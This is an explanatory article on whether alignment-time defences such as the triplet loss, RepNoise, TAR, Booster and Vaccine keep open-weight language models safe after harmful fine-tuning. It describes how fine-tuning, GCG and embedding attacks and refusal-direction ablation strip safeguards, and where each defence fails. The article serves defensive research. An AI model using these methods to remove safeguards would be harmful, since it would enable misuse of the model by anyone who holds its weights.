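# Testing whether alignment-time defences keep a language model safe after fine-tuning

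## What is an alignment-time defence, and what is it meant to withstand?

An alignment-time defence, or alignment-stage defence, is a change that a developer makes to a large language model's safety training before releasing the model. It is meant to keep the model's safeguards working when other people later train it further on their own data. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against such later modification in the past several years, but there is little agreement on how well any of them work. Papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best defences held for several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing defences, gives this gap as a reason for doubt, citing the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*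 (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively simple program that uses them to predict text. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, while developers of open-weight models put the checkpoint online for anyone to download. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute credits such releases with making research more open and the market less concentrated.

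Open weights also put most of the usual safeguards out of the developer's control, as Casper and colleagues explain. Filters that screen requests and answers run alongside the model, so a user who holds the weights can leave them off, and nobody monitors what that user asks. The developer also cannot recall the model. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update of GPT-4o was flattering users excessively and encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

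The remaining safety is in the weights themselves, and in current practice it comes mostly from refusal training. A pretrained model has learned to continue text but does not consistently refuse requests. Developers then train it on written examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and on human judgements of which answers are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback), until it refuses harmful requests and helps with the rest. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe this training as the industry's standard protection against misuse, and say that slight changes to the weights can remove it.

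### How further training removes a refusal

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to some task. Write $\theta$ for the released weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. Each of the $m$ examples has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user's request $u_i$ and a desired answer $a_i$. The trainer looks for

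$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

which is to say, for the change that makes the desired answers most probable. Refusals appear nowhere in this sum unless somebody puts them among the examples. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper form that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

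In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how little fine-tuning it takes to compromise a model's safety. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, and they directly fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

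| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each data set came with its own system prompt. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five weight updates for Llama-2. The models had become compliant in general rather than just memorising ten bad answers, since none of the test instructions overlapped with the training examples. This suggested to the authors that safety training makes only surface-level changes to a model.

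Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, studied how harmful fine-tuning changes a model internally. They took a Llama-2-7B without safety training, aligned it themselves so that they could track the process, and fine-tuned it on sentiment-classification data mixed with varying shares of harmful examples. As the harmful share grew, the model's error on its safety-training data rose, and its internal representations of those data drifted further from where alignment had left them. Training on harmful data alone also raised the probability of harmful answers the model had never seen, which fits the broad effect in the table. These quantities move together, and the survey proposes the drift only as a plausible cause. Accuracy on the sentiment task barely changed, so a customer who checked only that would not notice these changes.

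It is harder to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model less safe. Qi and colleagues suggest either that the model forgets its alignment or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes the problem to the training objective, which rewards compliance with the task but not preserving safety. The effect also varies. Harmfulness hardly changed when Huang and colleagues trained on sentiment data alone, but they had chosen a small learning rate (the size of each update) partly because it had this result. Qi and colleagues saw more damage from Alpaca with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. It may also matter that Alpaca trains a model to follow instructions, while sentiment data train it to label a sentence. Neither experiment separates these explanations.

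Both of these models are old, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that purely benign examples can also compromise more recent instruction-tuned models. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that benign fine-tuning increased harmfulness with little loss of capability.

### Where a defence can act

A defence can act during safety training, during the later fine-tuning, or after it. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), an earlier version of TamperBench, briefly defines all three. At the alignment stage, the developer adds something to safety training, such as small perturbations, harmful examples or simulated rounds of fine-tuning, so that later training does not easily shift the model's representations. At the fine-tuning stage, whoever runs the training job changes it, for instance by filtering the data, mixing in examples of refusal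 or freezing some layers. After fine-tuning, a defence can only repair the model. Antidote, for example, finds the weights that seem to carry the harmful behaviour and prunes them.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why providers do not usually repeat the safety training after every fine-tuning job. The alignment dataset is large, so repeating the training for each customer would be expensive, and the extra training may make the model worse at the task the customer paid for.

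Intervening during or after fine-tuning requires control over the fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers has that control, but the developer of an open-weight model is no longer involved by the time anyone fine-tunes it. This is why Hossain and colleagues concentrate on alignment-stage defences, the only one of the three kinds that comes with the released weights. Qi and colleagues did, however, suggest in 2023 that the open-source community could build training software that mixes in safety data by default. Such software might well protect honest users from accidents, but an attacker would just use different software.

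Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) observe in *Antibody* that an alignment-time defence is applied only once, but the developer must fix it before knowing how long anyone will fine-tune the model or at what learning rate. This is true of the triplet defence (Samuel Simko and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart, and of TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training.

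### The customer and the holder of the weights

Papers on these defences have two quite different adversaries in mind, and they do not always make clear which.

One possible attacker is a customer of a fine-tuning service. In the threat model that Huang and colleagues set out, the customer uploads a data set in which a share $p$ of the examples is harmful and the rest are ordinary. The customer cannot choose the training algorithm or its settings, and may not know that the harmful examples are there. When $p = 0$, this is benign fine-tuning. The provider controls everything else and builds the defence using its own harmful examples, which must differ from the customer's for the test to be meaningful. The provider succeeds if the fine-tuned model stays safe and learns the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defence. The harmful share in experiments is typically modest.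 Huang and colleagues track training with 10% harmful examples, and Nguyen and colleagues illustrate their method on mathematics problems with 20%.

The other adversary has downloaded the weights. This person chooses the learning rate, the number of steps and the training data, which can be entirely harmful, and can also modify the weights by means other than fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues assume this adversary. Some of the attacks in their benchmark come from work on slipping a little harmful data past a provider's checks. They run those attacks with 100% harmful data because someone who holds the weights has no checks to get past.

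A safeguard that withstood someone who holds the weights would also withstand a customer of a fine-tuning service, because anyone with the weights can run any job the service would run. The provider would still have to show that the model can learn its customers' tasks. Evidence doesn't carry over in the other direction, because a defence that survives 10% harmful data at a learning rate the provider chose may fail immediately against someone who changes both. Still, Stanford HAI (2024), in a policy brief on the 2023 experiments, pointed out that a fine-tuning service brings the risk profile of a closed model closer to that of an open one. Fine-tuning removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals even though nobody outside OpenAI had access to its weights.

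### Worst case, average case, and the rating of safes

How much a defence must withstand also depends on whether the worry is accident or malice. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, treat accidents as a matter of probabilities and attacks as a contest. Let $L(\theta, \delta)$ be the harm that a model with weights $\theta$ can do after a modification $\delta$. Applied to fine-tuning, their distinction comes to this. Somebody concerned with average-case safety wants

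$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim D}\,[L(\theta, \delta)],$$

where $D$ is the range of things that ordinary users do to models. Somebody concerned with worst-case security wants

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\delta \in A}\ L(\theta, \delta),$$

where $A$ is the set of modifications within an attacker's means. A weakness that users would hit once in a million attempts hardly registers in the average. An attacker who knows of it will use it every time, and so a single successful attack can sink a security claim. It does not follow that the defence is worthless, since a measure that determined attackers get round may still prevent a good many accidents. The authors' advice is to judge it separately on each count.

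A claim about the worst case means little until someone specifies what $A$ contains. In their work on durable safeguards, Qi and colleagues borrow a practice from safe makers. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Similarly, a developer could claim that a model resists fine-tuning, but not pruning, within a certain range of learning rates and up to a certain number of steps, and others could test that claim. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that defences can only make the work onerous, so a limited claim of this kind is probably the most that anyone can offer.

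The comparison makes the models look somewhat safer than they are, because a burglar has limited time before a guard arrives. Someone with a downloaded checkpoint can privately try many different settings, keep the run that worked and post the resulting model online for people who could not have made it themselves. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards are already in circulation. The relevant measure is therefore the effort needed to find a working attack, and a test that tries the same group of settings on every model will tend to underestimate what an attacker can do.

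### Refusing and not knowing

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still have the information. Refusal training changes how the model uses that information, and an attacker only needs to reverse the change. The alternative is to ensure the model lacks the information, either by filtering it out of the pretraining text or by "unlearning" it afterwards. In principle this makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to supply the missing information as well as undo any refusal training.

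The evidence that removal lasts is mixed. In the studies that Casper and colleagues review, filtering out data on whole scientific or engineering domains seems to build more durable safeguards, though one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering aimed at simpler propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not have the same lasting effect. Qi and colleagues found that unlearning methods said to remove information often leave it in the model in an easily recoverable form.

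Some defences come in both kinds or mix the two, which causes confusion when people compare results. TAR has one version meant to restrict knowledge useful for weapons and another meant to preserve refusals. Qi and colleagues tested only the first because the original paper reported at most marginal success with the second. The test for the knowledge version is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, on which the defended model should do no better than chance. RepNoise pushes the model's representations of harmful text towards random noise to remove the information, yet the RepNoise paper measured success by how often the model still declined harmful questions. A good result on one kind of test is not evidence about the other. Hossain and colleagues test the triplet defence only as a protection for refusals.

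### What counts as a successful attack

Hossain and colleagues use *tampering* to mean any change to a model's weights or internal representations that can undermine its safeguards, whether or not anyone intends it to. They count tampering as successful when the model complies with more unsafe requests than before and keeps most of its general capabilities. The second condition matters because rough training can leave a model that refuses nothing but has also lost most of its capabilities. Such a model may appear very dangerous if only compliance is measured, but it would give an attacker little practical help.

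The second condition is a choice about what to measure. Hossain and colleagues concede that not every successful attack has to meet it. Someone who wants to generate abusive messages in bulk, for instance, could still use a model that has lost its knowledge of chemistry.

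## How do the triplet defence and its rivals work?

The triplet defence acts on the numbers that a language model computes on its way to an answer, whereas ordinary safety training acts on the answer itself. The model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. It passes these lists through successive layers, each of which adds something to what it receives. The lists that leave each layer are the model's internal representation of the text at that depth. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so researchers can measure the distances between representations and train a model to increase or reduce them.

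*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) bases the triplet defence on an idea from an earlier method called circuit breakers. An attacker can word and format a harmful request in many ways, but the model has to represent roughly the same concept each time. Training that disrupts this representation may therefore also defend against wordings absent from the training data.

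### The triplet loss

Each training example pairs a prompt with a response. A harmful pair breaks the developer's rules and has a correct and informative response, while a benign pair breaks no rules. The method keeps the original model frozen and trains a copy of it, which becomes the defended model. For the same text, $h$ is the original model's representation and $h'$ is the defended model's.

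Simko and colleagues want four things from the new representations. Representations of benign text should stay close to where they were so that the model still works. Representations of harmful text should move away from their old positions, because those positions lead to harmful answers. Harmful and benign representations should lie far apart. Finally, harmful representations should lie close to one another, which leaves the model too little detail to answer any particular request and makes a uniform reply, such as a refusal, more likely.

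A triplet loss, which researchers first developed for face recognition, can express all of this. It compares a data point with a "positive" that it should be near and a "negative" that it should be far from. For the $i$-th harmful example the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_H = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d_{hp}(h'_{h,i},\, p_{h,i}) - d_{hn}(h'_{h,i},\, h_{h,i}) + m_h\big).$$

The subscript $h$ marks harmful text. The positive $p_{h,i}$ is the target for the new representation, and the negative is the example's own old representation $h_{h,i}$. The functions $d_{hp}$ and $d_{hn}$ measure distance to the positive and the negative. The margin $m_h$ sets how much farther the new representation must be from the negative than from the positive. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $x$ when $x$ is above zero and is zero otherwise, so the loss is zero once the example meets the margin.

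The benign loss has the same form with the roles changed:

$$\mathcal{L}_B = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d_{bp}(h_{b,i},\, h'_{b,i}) - d_{bn}(h'_{b,i},\, n_{b,i}) + m_b\big).$$

For benign text, the positive is the old representation $h_{b,i}$, so training keeps the new representation close to the old one. The negative $n_{b,i}$ is a point that benign representations should stay away from. Simko and colleagues set both $p_{h,i}$ and $n_{b,i}$ to the average of the defended model's harmful representations in the current training batch. Training therefore gathers harmful representations around that average and keeps benign ones away from it.

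The full loss averages over the $N$ examples of each kind in a batch and adds a third term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_B(i) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_H(i) + \gamma\, D_{KL}(\pi, \pi').$$

$\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the probabilities that the original and the defended model give to each possible next token of benign text, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much they differ. The experiments used the weights $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. All four distances were an equal mixture of Euclidean distance (how far apart two points are) and cosine distance (how much their directions differ). Training ran for 1,100 steps on 10,000 benign and 10,000 harmful examples, used representations from layers 20 to 31, and changed the model through LoRA matrices.

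The table below follows one harmful and one benign example through training. All the distances and both margins ($m_h = 4$ and $m_b = 2$) are invented.

| | Start | Partway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful example: distance to the harmful average | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful example: distance to its old position | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| $\mathcal{L}_H$ | 3 − 0 + 4 = 7 | 1 − 3 + 4 = 2 | 1 − 6 + 4 = −1, so 0 |
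| Benign example: distance to its old position | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Benign example: distance to the harmful average | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| $\mathcal{L}_B$ | 0 − 1 + 2 = 1 | 0.5 − 2 + 2 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 5 + 2 = −2.5, so 0 |
| $0.5\,\mathcal{L}_B + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_H$ | 3.3 | 1.05 | 0 |

Both examples start at their old positions because the two copies of the model are identical before training. By the end, the benign example has drifted by 0.5 and the triplet terms no longer penalise it, so only the Kullback-Leibler term is left to keep the model's answers as they were. The harmful example has also stopped contributing to the loss because it has cleared its margin, so the loss no longer pushes it farther.

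Simko and colleagues trained a second version with a method they call adversarial hard negative mining. Most released models already refuse plain harmful requests, so their representations of those requests may not show the model's state when it is about to comply. The researchers therefore insert a small trainable module at a random layer and train it to make the model produce harmful answers. They keep retraining the module as the model changes. The resulting representations make up 30% of the harmful examples, and the rest come from ordinary prompts.

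### Circuit breakers and RepBend as special cases

The loss for circuit breakers has only two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CB} = \alpha\,\lVert h_b - h'_b\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_h, h'_h)\big).$$

The first term keeps benign representations in place. The second penalises harmful representations that point in the same direction as before, and stops once the old and new directions are at right angles. The triplet loss can reproduce both terms. Setting the distances $d_{hp}$ and $d_{bn}$ to zero removes the harmful average. If $d_{hn}$ is the cosine distance, $1 - \cos(h'_h, h_h)$, and $m_h = 1$, the harmful loss becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 - (1 - \cos) + 1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\cos)$. The benign loss also matches if $d_{bp}$ is the squared Euclidean distance and there is no benign margin.

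RepBend (representation bending) pushes harmful representations away by Euclidean distance and rewards similarity among them. Simko and colleagues show that making the harmful representations similar in pairs is equivalent to pulling each one towards their average, so RepBend also fits the triplet form, apart from its own Kullback-Leibler term. In triplet terms, it differs in having an infinitely large margin. Its loss can keep falling without limit as the harmful representations move farther out, so whoever trains the model has to choose when to stop.

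Neither of the older methods has a loss term that explicitly separates new benign representations from new harmful ones. Simko and colleagues regard this term as important, but their evidence is weak. When they trained a version without it, the embedding attacks described below succeeded on 3 of 41 harmful requests, compared with 5 of 41 for the full loss. The full loss did slightly better against adversarial prompts. Both differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

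### What Simko and colleagues tested

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and two kinds of attack that don't change the model's weights. The first, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a harmful prompt. REINFORCE-GCG is a stronger variant. The second, an embedding attack, directly adjusts the numbers that enter the first layer, so it can use inputs that no text would produce.

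The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful behaviours. Two automatic judges scored the answers: HarmBench's own, which gives a yes or no, and StrongREJECT, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of requests on which an attack succeeded. A StrongREJECT score above 0.5 counts as a success.

| Model | REINFORCE-GCG (StrongREJECT) | GCG (StrongREJECT) | Embedding (StrongREJECT) | Embedding (HarmBench) |
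|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 40.0% | 18.8% | 90.2% | 100% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.8% | 1.4% | 29.3% | 90.2% |
| RepBend | 6.3% | 0% | 39.0% | 73.2% |
| Triplet | 0% | 0% | 12.2% | 65.9% |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 2.5% | 0% | 4.9% | 75.6% |

Both triplet versions beat their predecessors on the embedding attack when StrongREJECT is the judge, but the results are much less favourable with HarmBench's judge. Simko and colleagues think HarmBench's judge relies too heavily on the first words of an answer, and they show an example where it counted a practically harmless text as harmful. Their explanation is plausible for defences that make a model produce gibberish, but the result still depends heavily on the judge.

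The measured success of the embedding attack also depends on how many configurations are tried. The researchers ran the attack in six configurations and kept the most harmful answer to each request. Against circuit breakers, this succeeded on 29.3% of requests, compared with 12.2% for the best single configuration. The ranking of the defences also changed with the configuration. One configuration succeeded on 20% of requests against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers, while another succeeded on 2% against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers, so a paper that tried only one of them could have ranked either defence first.

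The defence did little damage to ordinary abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the triplet model scored 63.9% against 63.7% for the original, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 74.3% against 75.4%. RepBend fell to 49.1% on GSM8K. Results on a second model, Mistral 7B, were weaker. When scored with StrongREJECT, embedding attacks still succeeded on 34.1% of requests against the triplet defence, compared with 41.5% against circuit breakers. When scored with HarmBench's judge, they succeeded more often against the triplet defence than against circuit breakers, at 97.6% compared with 85.4%.

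### What the triplet loss leaves open to fine-tuning

None of these experiments involved fine-tuning. Simko and colleagues set out to make harmful replies improbable under any token or embedding input, with the released weights $\theta$ unchanged. The loss reflects this aim, since it measures every distance at $\theta$ and no term depends on $\theta + \Delta\theta$. Someone who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples can use any path from a harmful request to a compliant answer, without having to restore the old representations.

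The defence may not be hard to reverse. Simko and colleagues made the whole change through LoRA matrices of rank 16, where the rank limits how complex a change the matrices can make. Subtracting these matrices would restore the original model exactly, so a change of the same size can always undo the defence. An attacker would still have to find that change or another that works, but the defence's training loss has no term to make the search longer.

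Circuit breakers, the triplet defence's nearest relative, resist jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a refusal) well, but an earlier test found that this resistance did not hold after fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper that introduced TAR, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) ran five fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct with and without circuit breakers. Afterwards, jailbreak prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time on average with circuit breakers and 72.5% of the time with ordinary refusal training alone. A test of the triplet defence therefore has to fine-tune the model at many learning rates and for many lengths of time. Hossain and colleagues later ran such a test, and the results counted against the defence.

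### RepNoise: turning harmful representations into noise

RepNoise also changes internal representations, but it was designed with fine-tuning in mind from the start. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) counts a defence as successful only if making the model harmful takes more training steps than an attacker has the resources to run. The model must also keep its abilities, the defence must work on unseen harmful examples, and other people must still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless tasks.

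Li and colleagues set the method against experiments by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning often put only a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, and a further change could remove it. RepNoise tries to take out what lies under the wrapper. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

$\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the usual prediction error on harmless text, which training keeps low. $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is the prediction error on harmful answers, which training drives up because the term has a minus sign. $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights as before. If those representations were pure noise whatever the request, later layers would have no information from which to produce a harmful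 answer. The researchers apply the noise term layer by layer and estimate the distance from samples.

The noise term accounts for most of the defence's effect. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of Llama-2-7b-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails data set. A classifier then rated the harmfulness of new answers from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Before attack | 1,000 examples, learning rate $3\times10^{-5}$ | 10,000 examples, $3\times10^{-5}$ | 10,000 examples, $8\times10^{-5}$ |
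|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Vaccine | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Without the noise term, the defence mostly altered the last few layers. To test whether depth mattered, the researchers applied the full defence while freezing parts of the model. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made little difference. When they froze the first ten or so layers, the attacked model scored 0.72 or 0.73, about as badly as an undefended model under a strong attack. The protection therefore depends on changes to the early layers, which is some evidence that RepNoise changes the model more than superficially.

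The defended model could still learn harmless tasks. After training on five data sets for turning structured data into sentences, it scored within 0.01 of the undefended model. Training on one of the five seems to have weakened the defence, because a harmful attack afterwards reached 0.27.

Rosati and colleagues report that higher learning rates and more data can defeat RepNoise, and that it is sensitive to its own training settings. It held up against categories of harm that they had kept out of its training, but those came from the same data set as the categories it was trained on. An attack with a different set of harmful questions, HEx-PHI, defeated it. A test of RepNoise therefore has to use harmful examples from a source that the defender did not train on, and learning rates above the three in the paper.

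### TAR: rehearsing the attack

TAR puts the attack inside the training. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an adversary who can do anything to the weights within a limited budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning, and who won't spend a large part of what it cost to train the model in the first place. They begin with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, and then repeat the following round many times:

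1. Pick an attack from a prepared set and fine-tune the current model with it for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked model is, and work out which change to its weights would make it safer.
3. Go back to the weights as they were before the attack and apply that change to them. This is the outer loop.
4. In the same update, correct any loss of ordinary ability.

As a formula, the defender looks for

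$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

$\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of rehearsed attacks, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after one of them. The tamper-resistance loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, is high when the attacked model is unsafe. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ combines the prediction error on harmless text with how far the model's representations of that text have moved. The two $\lambda$s are weights. This is the first loss in the chapter to measure the model after someone has changed it.

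Step 3 uses an approximation. The attack's path depends on the starting weights, and an exact calculation would have to trace that dependence back through all 64 steps. This would take too much computation for a model with billions of weights, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift and applies the correction directly to the starting weights. It also saves computation by measuring the loss at several points along one simulated attack, instead of simulating separate attacks of different lengths.

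The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ turned out to be important. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues reward high entropy, meaning that the attacked model should spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps. They chose it because when they tried the obvious option of maximising the attacker's own training error, the model learned to make the error rise sharply for the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. For refusals, they use pairs of answers, one a refusal and one harmful, and train the model to still prefer the refusal after the attack, using DPO (direct preference optimisation), a standard method of training on such pairs.

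TAR worked much better for restricting knowledge than for preserving refusals. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing gives 25%, undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 70.5%. The TAR version scored 28.1% before any attack and 35.2% on average after 26 fine-tuning attacks, while models defended with rival methods returned to between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered the score on unrelated questions from 67.3% to 54.7%. A smaller $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ kept that score at 62.5% but raised the average biosecurity score after attack to 39.9%. In the refusal version, jailbreak prompts still succeeded 63.9% of the time after five fine-tuning attacks, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training, and the model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

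TAR can only prepare a model for attacks that resemble those simulated in its training. In earlier versions, an attack that trained first on harmless text and then on hazardous text recovered much of the biosecurity knowledge, with an average score of 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the training set, two 500-step versions reached only 29.7%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch a weakness once they know of it, but it is equally evidence that an attack left out of training may work. The final defence was still uneven against LoRA and similar parameter-efficient methods, and against some learning rates outside the range it had trained on.

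A test of TAR should therefore include types of attack absent from $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ and runs much longer than 64 steps. It should also measure the model's general ability after the attack, because Tamirisa and colleagues found that when the safeguard held, the attacked model had usually lost general knowledge too. They do not count this against the method, since keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem, but they note that an honest user would suffer the same loss if their data happened to contain some hazardous material. Fine-tuning on clean economics texts worked normally and raised the biosecurity model's score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%.

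### Booster: making the first step unprofitable

Booster rehearses a much shorter attack. According to Hossain and colleagues' description, it adds a penalty to safety training for the improvement that one step of harmful fine-tuning would bring to the attacker. Written out, the objective is roughly

$$\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta - \alpha g)\big].$$

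$L_{\text{safe}}$ is the error on the safe answers that the developer wants, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the error on harmful answers, which an attacker tries to reduce. Harmful fine-tuning would move the weights in the direction $-g$, $\alpha$ is the size of the simulated step, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one harmful step would cut $L_{\text{harm}}$ from 3.0 to 2.2. The term in brackets is then 0.8, and training pushes it down. Unlike RepNoise, which trains for a high error on harmful answers, Booster only flattens the slope of that error, so that a harmful step reduces it very little.

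The method is attractive because simulating one step takes little compute. But after that step the attacker is at a new set of weights, where the penalty may not have flattened the loss, and the attacker can also choose a step size other than $\alpha$. This is a realistic worry, because TAR had early trouble with models that resisted for only a few steps, although it involved a different loss. Hossain and colleagues include Booster, TAR, T-Vaccine and RSN-Tune among the defences designed for attackers weaker than someone who holds the weights and trains at full strength. It would be useful to know how Booster's protection changes as an attack gets longer, takes larger steps and contains a higher share of harmful data.

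### Vaccine, T-Vaccine and other training under disturbance

Harmful fine-tuning makes a model's representations of its safety data drift, as Huang and colleagues measured. Vaccine prepares the model for such drift without simulating any fine-tuning. During safety training it disturbs the embeddings and teaches the model to give the safe answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ L_{\text{safe}}(\theta, \epsilon).$$

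Here $\epsilon$ is the disturbance and $\rho$ is its maximum size. The inner part of the formula is a search for the disturbance that most damages the safe answers, and the outer part adjusts the weights to limit that damage. T-Vaccine (targeted Vaccine) does this only in the layers that matter most for safety.

The hope is that a model which stays safe under every small disturbance will also stay safe when fine-tuning shifts its representations by a similar amount, but an attacker can shift them further. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments, Vaccine helped against the weakest attack in the table above and hardly at all against the others, and raising $\rho$ from 1 to 10 made almost no difference. The comparison is a little unfair to Vaccine, because Rosati and colleagues class it with methods that assume the defender still controls the fine-tuning, whereas their attacks used only harmful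 examples. A fair test would cover attacks by both customers of a fine-tuning service and people who hold the weights.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also disturbs the model's internal representations during training, but it chooses disturbances that bring out harmful behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite them. The triplet defence's hard negatives borrow from this idea. LAT prepares a model for attacks that alter its representations but leave its weights fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it tests whether the protection extends to a kind of change not included in the training.

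ReFAT trains a model to resist one form of tampering, refusal ablation. Researchers have found that refusal in many models depends largely on a single direction in the space of representations, and deleting that direction stops most refusals. ReFAT simulates the deletion during training so that the model learns to refuse without relying on that direction. Resistance to the deletion is little evidence of resistance to fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals in other ways, so a test has to include both.

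### SDD, CTRL and RSN-Tune

SDD (self-degraded defence) is meant to make a model less capable if an attacker removes its refusals. It trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later training on harmful answers also damages the model's general abilities. Testers have to measure what the tampered model can still do, because counting refusals after an attack can't show whether the defence worked. They also have to let the attacker look for settings that remove the safeguard but preserve those abilities.

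CTRL (clean data curation) rewrites the training text to lower its perplexity, making it easier for a language model to predict, on the theory that safe responses tend to be predictable. It aims to counter both harmful material in the original training data and later malicious fine-tuning. The method does not restrict how later data can change the weights, so it is an open question how much harmful data would undo the benefit of the cleaner training text. A test should increase the amount until the defence fails.

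RSN-Tune (robust safety neuron tuning) aims to stop harmless fine-tuning from accidentally weakening a model's refusals. It identifies "safety neurons", individual units in the network that are consistently active on harmful requests, excludes any that ordinary tasks also depend on, and trains the rest to refuse. Harmless fine-tuning should then mostly alter the neurons that ordinary tasks use and leave the refusals alone. Harmful fine-tuning is likely to alter the safety neurons themselves, so a test of RSN-Tune needs both kinds of fine-tuning.

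## Why can the defences' own published results not be compared?

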